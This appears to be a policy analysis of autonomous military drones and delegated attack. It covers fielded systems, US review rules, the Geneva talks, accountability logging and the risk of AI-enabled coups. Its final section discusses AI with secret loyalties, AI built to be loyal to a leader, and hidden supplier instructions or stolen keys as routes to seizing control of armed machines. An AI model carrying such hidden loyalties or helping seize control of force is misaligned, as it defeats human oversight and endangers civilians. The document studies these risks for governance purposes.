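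It is less clear how often Russia uses this ability. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, the agency also found that an operator can fly the drone by video over a mobile-phone network, so some V2U strikes may have been ordinary piloted attacks. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that nobody has established what the drone's makers trained it to engage. A drone that attacks only tanks would have the same computer as one that attacks anything with wheels, so without the settings it is impossible to say what engagement policy the Russian commander chose, or whether there was much of a policy.

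In a later case, Russia may have delegated a drone's flight but left the choice of target with a person. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Russian drone that hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board and no visible control antenna. Ukraine believes that navigation and targeting may now run without humans. The missing antenna is a good reason to think that nobody steered the drone at the end. But a facility doesn't move, so someone could have picked it before launch and loaded its position or picture.

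### What the United States has tried

American forces have several orchestration programs but no equivalent of Delta. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven, the targeting system used in the strikes on Iran, a formal program and in effect the main system in its effort to connect the services. CSIS objects that Maven gives commanders a shared picture of intelligence but doesn't plan drone missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of machines. The services are also building their own systems, and manufacturers such as Anduril and AeroVironment supply software that directs the drones they make.

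If the thirty machines in the valley came from three makers, a commander's staff might have to enter the same engagement policy in three programs. A mistake in one program would leave ten machines following different rules from the rest. The Army tried to reduce this problem in May 2026 with Operation Jailbreak, an event at Fort Carson where companies worked on getting their systems to exchange data.

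The Pentagon is working on the same problem through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. On 13 January 2026 it challenged industry to produce software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), relaying the department's announcement of 19 November, reports that the operator will be able to "task, manage and understand" the vehicles while the software coordinates them. The announcement gives no fleet size and doesn't address who would approve an attack. The programme is so far evidence only of what the Pentagon wants, because the department will not publish results until the challenge ends.

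A company trial in Florida, also on 13 January, gives a better idea of what such software can do. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads. According to the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, Auterion, the software's maker, had shown ten drones from three manufacturers working together in Munich the month before. Both trials aimed to let one person direct more drones, and in the Florida trial, at least, that person still approved the attack.

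One American company, Fortem, does claim to have delegated attack completely. In Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*, the company reports that five interceptor drones stopped five incoming ones and that its software planned every interception "without any human involvement". This is much closer to Aegis than to a search for rocket launchers, because the targets were unmanned and flying pre-programmed attacks, and the system was defending a fixed site. The worst plausible mistake would be to hit a crewed aircraft, as Patriot did.

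Collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are much further from that. The Air Force flight that Search supervised tested only basic flying. The Navy held a partly simulated trial off California on 11 December 2025. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) presents it as a step towards coordinating crewed and uncrewed aircraft. So far the public evidence is about delegated movement.

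### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants a single headquarters for these machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it, and a temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. The team's 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operational capability, when the command can start doing part of its job. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

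The date could slip, because a new command of this kind needs legislation. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authority is already available. The headquarters might then open on time, but with fewer powers than Hegseth described.

The new command's approved mission doesn't specify how much its systems may decide, and a commander could require approval for every attack by the machines it supplies. But if the military bought machines faster than the services could train supervisors, requests for approval would back up, and approving attacks in advance would start to look attractive. The plan to create robotics careers in each service may therefore matter as much as the purchases.

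### Sweden, Britain and China

The clearest published trial of delegated attack on a ground target took place in Sweden in January 2026, though the technology press reported it only in September. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone chose its target but relied on a map drawn by a human. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026), people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed a button to start it. The drone then detected several objects on a snowy test range, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but didn't use it.

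On the four-level scale of involvement, this was supervision with a veto. If the pilot had left, it would have been the fourth level, even though the drone would have behaved the same way.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action*, published in February 2026 by the developer, Scaleout, explains that the drone gives each detected object a weighted score, using criteria that people set for the mission, and pursues whichever scores highest. It can switch targets if a better one comes into view. Scaleout's account differs from the press reports. It names a different drone, lists the targets as launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, and describes a mission with "no network connection", while InternetUA describes a continuous link. The accounts may cover different flights in the same demonstration, or the link may have existed without the drone depending on it. The trial is good evidence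 that a small drone can select and pursue targets this way, but it doesn't show how often the drone gets it wrong, because Scaleout doesn't report how many attempts it made.

Like an auction, a ranking always puts something first, so it can't settle whether an attack is permissible. If the only objects in view were a tractor and a school bus, the drone would need a separate test to rule out both. Trials on a closed range with no civilians can't show whether that test works.

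Scaleout plans to update the drones with a system that can train the recognition software on data from each battalion and send the new version to whole groups of drones without manual work. This should help against new camouflage. But a commander could set a certainty threshold using error rates measured for one version, and a different version could be applying that threshold a few days later. The engagement policy would need to name the software version it was written for.

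Britain mostly has plans and trials. Its Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". RUSI thinks current technology is better described as one operator running many platforms, and expects the earliest gains to be in movement. For example, a single team could plan a strike by tens of long-range drones that can reroute themselves when they meet jamming. The British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, which gives it a reason to want each of them to run many drones.

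In the 2026 Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, soldiers from Britain, Australia and the United States programmed drone swarms that flew over woodland, "autonomously picking out targets", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). A force that delegates the search for targets in this way can still leave the attack to a person.

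Some of the alarm about Chinese drone demonstrations rests on poor evidence. RUSI notes that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan sometimes draw on light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. A light show demonstrates that a very large number of drones can fly precisely, but the drones don't have to find anything or cope with enemy jamming.

### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS judged in mid-2026 that nobody had fielded a drone able to handle a whole mission. Taken literally, this contradicts other parts of the same analysis, which calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

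They are consistent only if the judgment applies a stricter standard than the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which doesn't require a drone to plan its own route. A drone that flies a route planned by its crew and then attacks any tank it recognises would fail CSIS's test but still be an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

By the lower standard, full autonomy has existed for decades. InternetUA points to the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can detect and attack radar transmitters by itself. Few civilian objects emit a signal like a radar's, so the engagement policy can be short. The V2U matters because it may be doing the same with targets it has to recognise by camera, which is much harder to do reliably.

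Nothing published since then clearly overturns CSIS's stricter judgment. The Swedish drone met much of the standard, but this was in a trial. Fink and Westlake, writing in September, still described a human confirming the target. UNITED24 Media cites analysts who called Swarmer's missions the first known routine use of swarms in war, while RUSI writes that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Both can be true, since one unit can use swarms routinely while they remain rare in the war as a whole.

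The public record probably understates delegated attack, though. A force that lets drones choose targets has little reason to announce it, and companies selling to Western governments prefer to emphasise the human who approves. But Ukrainian intelligence has reason to emphasise how dangerous Russian weapons are. The V2U is most likely to change the answer, and a single recovered drone with readable mission settings would be better evidence than all the current descriptions of it.

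### Movement, search and attack compared

In this table, a force has delegated attack only if the machine can start an attack on a particular target that no person has chosen or approved. If a person orders the strike and the machine only chooses when to drop the bomb, the force has not delegated attack.

| Case | Machines | Delegated movement | Delegated target search | Delegated attack | Evidence |
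|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strike drone, Ukraine and Russia | One per pilot | Some help with navigation | Some help with recognition | No | Combat |
| Swarmer | Usually 3 | Yes | Yes, in a zone the operator sets | Apparently not | Combat |
| Operation Spiderweb | 117 | Partly | No | No | Combat |
| Shahed salvos | Up to hundreds | Yes, on preset routes | No | No | Combat |
| V2U | 2 to about 6 | Yes | Yes, reportedly | Possibly | Combat, mainly from Ukrainian intelligence |
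| Molniya without an antenna | 1 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Combat, from one recovered drone |
| Harpy | Varies | Yes | Yes, for radars | Yes, for radars | In service |
| Auterion in Florida | 3 | Yes | Not shown | No | Trial |
| Fortem interceptors | 5 | Yes | Yes, for drones | Yes, for drones | Trial, maker's claim |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Not announced | Planned | Not announced | Not announced | Announcement |
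| Collaborative combat aircraft | Few | Yes | Not shown | No | Trials |
| Swedish test | 1 | Yes | Yes, in a human-drawn area | Yes, with a pilot standing by | Trial |
| Salisbury Plain experiment | Several swarms | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Trial |

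## Who is responsible, and what gets reviewed

In most of these cases a person chose each target, so it is fairly clear who decided on the attack. Responsibility for the decision is much less clear in an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago, in which ten autonomous drones dived into a field and killed at least two combatants. The people who launched the drones chose the field, but apparently no person chose the individual targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI identified them: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

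Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and therefore fails to capture attacks like this one. Burak Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute argues nearly the opposite, that the law binds a commander who sends a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike, and that it needs to be applied earlier, not rewritten. Oktenli is right that the rules apply, but several of them assume that someone is still making decisions when the attack happens, which may not be true under command by policy.

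### What the law requires of a policy

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States isn't, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A policy set hours earlier can satisfy it if the commander has good reason to believe that everything the policy permits the machines to attack will be military. A policy of attacking "everything in this field" could pass that test on a front line that civilians have left. But because it selects targets only by location, it wouldn't spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. A weapons-free order on land would nearly reverse that presumption.

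The law sets no acceptable error rate. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target generally commits no war crime. But a commander who sends the thirty machines into the quieter version of the valley can expect about two of their eleven attacks to hit civilian vehicles. It is unsettled whether the law should treat these mistakes, which are unintended but predictable before launch, as a failure of distinction, as expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage, or as a sign that the commander should have taken more care.

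Proportionality depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole two-hour search is a single attack, the commander can weigh the expected harm against the expected advantage once, before launch, but has to include the harm from every strike the policy permits. A policy that permits six strikes and two civilian deaths in each would require the commander to justify twelve possible civilian deaths. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has to assess each one in advance, for targets that nobody has found.

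The duty to take precautions is the hardest to meet with a policy. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If refugees come down the road at 07:15 and a machine's camera records them while no person is watching, it is doubtful that their presence has "become apparent" to anyone. A commander can partly solve this by writing the duty into the policy, for example by requiring machines to suspend attacks when traffic rises above a set level.

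Which precautions are feasible also depends on the communications link. When jamming has cut all contact, nobody can supervise the machines, and a narrow policy may be the best precaution available. If the link works and an officer is free, the same policy could be unlawful, because the officer could easily check each target.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Reviewers can't examine unwritten orders, so for these machines they have to consider the range of orders that commanders could give. Oktenli wants reviewers to examine the composition rule too, and to be able to say before launch where a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation.

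Under command responsibility, a commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. A commander is also responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This second form doesn't cover a machine's actions, because a machine can't commit a crime. It could still apply to a general who knew that a staff officer was writing reckless engagement policies.

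The main gap in individual responsibility is for carelessness. War crimes generally require intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An officer who forgets to add a condition about people near the launchers may therefore have committed no crime, even if dozens die. The state remains responsible for an unlawful attack, but the officer might face only military discipline, or no penalty at all. Similarly, in the Tornado shootdown, the crew followed their rules of engagement, and other people had written the classification criteria that led the computer to misclassify the aircraft.

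Oktenli also cites Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who gave four reasons why autonomous weapons make accountability difficult. The law is unsettled, unpredictable software worsens old disputes about blame, responsibility is spread among many contributors, and commanders may be unable to foresee what the system will do. Better engineering can partly address the last problem, but not the other three.

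### Three standards for human control

The British disarmament group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, did much to popularise the demand for meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states want a treaty that preserves it. The group's best argument, made by its leader, Richard Moyes, is that human decision-making stops being meaningful if nobody knows how a system reached its decision, where its information came from or how current it was. An officer with 12 seconds per picture may be in that position, and so may a commander who signs a policy without knowing which vehicles the classifier mistakes for launchers.

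"Meaningful" human control has no agreed definition. Requiring that a person be able to affect each attack would rule out even the twenty-minute attack on warships in an empty patch of sea, which seems safer for civilians than many piloted strikes in towns. But if a tightly limited order is enough, the standard permits much of what the United States wants to do. Hepworth and colleagues object that the idea assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them.

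The United States prefers a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A crew with seconds to stop a missile can't exercise the same judgment as a staff with all morning to find a launcher, so one fixed requirement would be too strict for the crew or too lax for the staff. According to Just Security, the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Under this standard, people can also exercise judgment when they design the weapon, train its operators and write its orders.

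The flexibility is also the weakness, because "appropriate" sets no minimum. An official could defend either a two-hour or a twenty-hour window for the valley as appropriate. The officials who make that judgment also work for the department that wants the weapon.

Supporters of meaningful human command note that armed forces already assign responsibility through orders. A general answers for a division without seeing each shot, and an engagement policy is an order that records who issued it and when. Hepworth and colleagues cite a description of mission command that divides it into setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can do the first three before launch, but monitoring progress requires contact with the machines. So even by this standard, a commander who launches machines that are out of reach fulfills only part of the role.

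The main objection is that responsibility through orders works partly because a person receives the order as well as gives it. A lieutenant who receives an unlawful order has a duty to refuse it, and can face trial for obeying. When the general's order goes to a machine, no second person judges whether it is lawful or answers for carrying it out. The general is just as responsible as before, but civilians lose the protection of a subordinate who might refuse.

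Meaningful human command is therefore most useful after an attack, when someone has to establish who gave the order, and less useful beforehand for deciding whether the order is good enough. For that decision, the demand for control is more useful, because it means checking what the commander knows, how recent that information is, and who can intervene. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which borrows from both older positions and leaves open how much control a given context needs.

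### How the United States reviews autonomous weapons

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three separate checks on American weapons. A legal review determines whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, and testing establishes what the weapon can do. The third, a review by senior officials, applies only to some autonomous weapons, under rules in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

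A weapon that needs this senior review must pass it twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and a preliminary legal review is complete |
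| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests under realistic conditions, adequate training, a system for monitoring changes in use, and a completed legal review |

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very large. The exemption covers only the use of force against objects.
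- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

The thirty machines searching for launchers under a standing policy fit none of these exemptions, so they would need both approvals. They would need neither if every machine had to wait for a person to choose its target and had no autonomous mode. The programme would then have to document why it was exempt, but none of the senior officials would have to agree. A departmental working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only on request.

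"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a force can learn a good deal about a weapon before it needs the second approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the review. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to report it. Other parts of the directive require weapons testing and legal review, so waiving the senior review should leave those duties in place. Even so, almost any new weapon can look urgent in a war, when a rushed approval could do the most harm.

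### When a new order changes the weapon

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. These criteria mostly suit weapons that engineers modify. A commander can change what the machines do just as much by rewriting the engagement policy, but the directive requires a review for only some of those changes.

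| Change to the order | Likely effect | Fresh senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| From rocket launchers to all military lorries | Many more civilian vehicles resemble the target | Yes, if lorries are outside the approved targets |
| From desert to farmland | The classifier may make more mistakes | Yes, if farmland is outside the approved environments |
| From two hours to twenty, with steady traffic | Wrong attacks rise from 17 to 68 percent of the total | Not clearly |
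| From weapons tight to weapons free | Unidentified vehicles become possible targets | Not clearly |
| From "three of five must agree" to "any one machine" | The chance of attacking a civilian lorry rises from about 2 to 24 percent | Only if this counts as a substantial change to the algorithms |
| From approving each target to a veto | Silence no longer prevents an attack | Yes, for an exempt semi-autonomous weapon outside the other exemptions |

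The last change needs review because commanders have a separate duty to ensure that nobody, without specific approval, employs or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. "Employs" covers a change of orders that leaves the machine untouched. But if senior officials have already approved a weapon with both modes, a commander can switch it from approval mode to veto mode without asking them again.

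The directive ties a weapon's time limit to the commander's intentions. A commander who intends the machines to hunt for twenty hours therefore complies with it, even if the officials who approved the weapon saw test results for only two.

Testing rules offer another way to catch such changes. After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes must undergo appropriate testing. The Pentagon's operational test office can require more tests for each new "operating state", and a change in how a weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. If a machine used to go from "target found" to "waiting for approval" to "attacking", a policy that removes the middle step arguably creates a new route through the states, even though the code hasn't changed. But someone would have to tell the test office about the policy. The office may also have fewer resources, since the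 Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Sending every new order to three senior officials would be impractical. They could instead approve a weapon for a tested range of settings, such as time windows of up to two hours, a minimum certainty score and a maximum density of civilian traffic. Commanders could write any policy inside that range, and software could block any policy outside it until someone with the right authority approved it. By approving the range, the officials would be approving the policies inside it along with the weapon.

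Software updates also complicate review. Wood and Hamilton point out that recognition models benefit from retraining on recent data from the war, and that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. The directive requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, but it also requires fresh senior review when the algorithms differ substantially, without defining "substantially". A series of small updates could change a weapon substantially without any one of them triggering a review, so it would be safer to compare each version with the one that officials approved than with the previous one.

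Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. The companies could choose whether and when to consult them. This should catch problems while they are still cheap to fix, but it doesn't cover the policy that a brigade's staff writes on the morning of an operation, which an adviser at the company won't see.

### Is orchestration software a weapon?

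CSIS proposes a wider definition that would cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions. The argument is that reviewers should examine whatever makes the decision. If they examine only the drones, a contractor could replace the software that picks targets without anyone having to review the new version.

But CSIS then goes beyond its own definition and would apply the directive to any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that plans fuel deliveries, since aircraft can't strike without fuel. If the senior officials had to review all such software, they would have little time for the programs that choose targets.

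The Just Security article proposes a modest update in which the Pentagon would keep its categories, clarify how tightly defined a "specific target group" must be, and state where AI agents that plan and carry out military actions would fit. This would preserve continuity, since officials, companies and allies already know the terms. The article comes closer to the other proposal when it acknowledges that autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected systems instead of in the individual weapon, which would make definitions built around the weapon harder to apply.

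The existing directive arguably covers the most important case, because drones that fly to targets chosen by software don't qualify as semi-autonomous. The drones and the software together would therefore need senior review. However, the directive's exclusion for systems that are not weapons leaves some doubt. A revised directive could remove that doubt by treating software as part of the weapon whenever it can assign a target to a weapon and start an attack without a person's approval.

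Under that rule, the definition would not cover Maven as long as people approve each strike. But people may approve nearly everything such a program recommends, so recommendation software needs its own tests, including tests of how often people catch its mistakes.

### The revised directive and the Senate bill

NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum, ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It also requires yearly reviews, which according to CSIS put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of technologies, places accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their results and correct them. CSIS takes this as support for reviewing the software as well as the munitions.

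As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public. Wood and Hamilton, writing almost three weeks after the deadline, still treated the revision as a proposal. The Pentagon may have finished a text without publishing it, but its staff and suppliers can't be expected to follow rules they haven't seen.

The memorandum followed a dispute over how far AI companies may restrict military use of their models. Liang reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March.

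Congress may settle some of these questions by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds concrete requirements. Weapons would have to:

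- allow human supervision and have a way for people to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement

These requirements would give "appropriate" some content, but it is less clear what they would mean for machines out of radio contact. A weapon can "allow" supervision in principle while flying behind a hill where nobody can supervise it. If the bill requires a working way to stop every attack, it removes much of the reason for command by policy under jamming. It changes little if it requires only a stop function that works while the radio link is up. Congress could resolve this by stating which requirement it intends.

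The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might do the most good, if units report honestly. Patriot crews would have benefited from an early record of every friendly aircraft that the computer classified as a missile, including the many times nobody fired.

The House committee's version is much less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and to consider many of the same issues in doing so, but it leaves more of the decisions to the department. In the summer, Liang described the Senate provisions' passage through Congress as uncertain.

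The Senate draft also calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command that would develop doctrine and train forces while other commands directed operations. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would need a similar division. Vincent reports that its founding team was due to send the armed forces guidance on setting it up by 4 December, and to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of that month. If the new command supplies engagement policies with its machines, an officer in the field may approve a policy that somebody else wrote. The record of each order should therefore name both the policy's author and the officer who put it into force.

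### The talks in Geneva

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by 2026, and the convention's review conference in Geneva was the last good opportunity.

The UN arms conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United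 States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording weakened over the last two days. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, and later an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so its judgment of the outcome is partisan, but other reports agree on the result.

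The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". The parties did agree to work on a text, which makes a treaty easier to reach, but the two countries that resisted hardest can still block a binding version in 2028. Supporters may do better to negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, though a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the most important developers.

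A strong treaty could greatly change command by policy. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting what the others may target and how long, where and at what scale they may be used. Those limits closely resemble the conditions in an engagement policy, so international law would set part of what a commander now chooses. Under such rules, a two-hour search for launchers in an empty valley might be lawful, but the attack on the field near Bakhmut would not be.

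### What logs can show

Whichever rules apply, investigators can enforce them only if they can reconstruct what happened. Suppose one of the thirty machines destroys a farm lorry at 07:20. A good log would record which version of the engagement policy the machine carried, who wrote and approved it, when the machine received it, the software version, the state of the link, and the value of each condition when the machine attacked. Oktenli would add which pieces of evidence led to the machine's conclusion and when each step happened.

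Investigators can use such a record to distinguish mistakes that look identical from the ground. If the policy never required the machines to check for civilian vehicles, the commander and staff bear most of the responsibility. If the commander's order included that check but the machine's copy omitted it, the orchestration software is at fault, and investigators should turn to the people who built and tested it. If an officer approved the lorry after two seconds, they should examine the conduct of both the officer and whoever gave that officer three requests a minute. If every condition was met and the classifier was wrong, they should ask whether the people who approved the weapon knew its error rate and accepted it.

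An investigator also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. Engineers can add a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that changing an entry later creates a mismatch. Someone who controls the machine could recalculate all the codes to hide a change, so the machine should regularly send its latest code to a separate computer for comparison.

Even a perfect log records only the inputs the machine received, which may have been false. Oktenli describes an enemy who gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks, so that its records stay consistent. For example, false navigation signals that shifted a machine's estimated position by 10 metres a day would move it 300 metres in a month. Each day's log would look normal, and the log for the attack would show a target outside a hospital's protected zone when the target was actually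 next to the hospital. Oktenli therefore wants forces to treat protecting the accuracy of the inputs as a separate duty from keeping the records. To check the inputs afterwards, an investigator needs evidence from outside the system, such as satellite photographs, wreckage or witnesses.

Logs are also a poor record of human thought. They can record that an officer pressed "approve" at 07:18 and had the picture open for nine seconds, but not whether the officer looked at it properly or understood what the machine would do next.

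Many logs won't survive. A drone that attacks by flying into its target destroys its own memory, and if the enemy is jamming the link, it can't send a copy home first. The attacks with the least human supervision would then also leave the least evidence. Machines in a group could pass short summaries of their logs to each other at close range before an attack, so that any machine that returns brings back part of the others' records. A commander could also require a saved copy of the log before any attack. Jamming would then prevent some lawful attacks, but somebody could account for the attacks that went ahead.

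## Control of armed force by fewer people

Sometimes an unlawful order fails because the people who receive it won't carry it out, whereas investigators and courts usually act only after an attack. On 29 October 1956, an Israeli major ordered border police to shoot anyone outdoors during a curfew. Many villagers were still at work in the fields and had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly 50 people on their way home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order, but most let people through. The court that tried the killers held that soldiers must refuse an order so plainly illegal that a "black flag" flies over it.

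The major's order was in effect an engagement policy. It set a place, a time and a class of target, and made no exception for people who didn't know about the curfew. The officers who let villagers pass made that exception themselves, but machines applying the same policy would have shot people in every village.

### The refusal argument

The argument that autonomous weapons weaken this check has five steps:

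1. To use an army against civilians or against its own government, a leader needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of them may refuse, stall or warn others, and the leader knows it.
3. Autonomous machines can do much of the same work with far fewer people, and they apply whatever policy they receive.
4. The leader then has to win over only those few people, and can choose them for loyalty.
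5. Some orders that would have failed, or that no leader would have risked giving, therefore become possible.

At three to six people per piloted drone, flying 3,000 drones at once takes 9,000 to 18,000 people. If one person can direct about a hundred machines by plan, as in DARPA's exercises, 30 people could direct all 3,000, though many others would have to maintain them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people then deploy. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They also point out that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded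 with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discussed the paper with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. He argues that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about such weapons is too few "fingers on the button". The next month, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he gave the example of an army of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. He didn't rule out building such a fleet, because an adversary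 might build one, but he first wanted a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports that he contrasted these drones with human soldiers, who work within a framework of discipline, ethics and norms.

The third step is the weakest at present. Swarmer's software still needs three people for three drones, and even if one person could supervise a hundred, 10 million drones would need 100,000 supervisors. Amodei's example depends on software that replaces nearly all of them. But a coup could need far fewer drones, so the argument could apply long before anyone has 10 million.

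### Who could hold this power

Amodei lists the actors he worries about in order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. Within a country, it is more useful to ask who could control the machines and what access that person would need.

| Person | Access needed | What stands in the way now |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Lawful authority over the forces, and a way to get orders to the machines | Officers and technicians who must pass the order on, courts, the legislature |
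| Commander | The keys that sign orders for the unit's machines | Superiors who can cancel the keys, other units, limited ammunition |
| Software administrator | The right to change software or keys on many machines | Checks by colleagues, access logs, no authority over troops or supplies |
| Supplier | A channel for updates, or hidden instructions built in before delivery | Government testing, networks the company can't reach, the risk of discovery |
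| Intruder | Stolen keys, or control of the system that distributes updates | Authentication of orders, network security, no help from inside |

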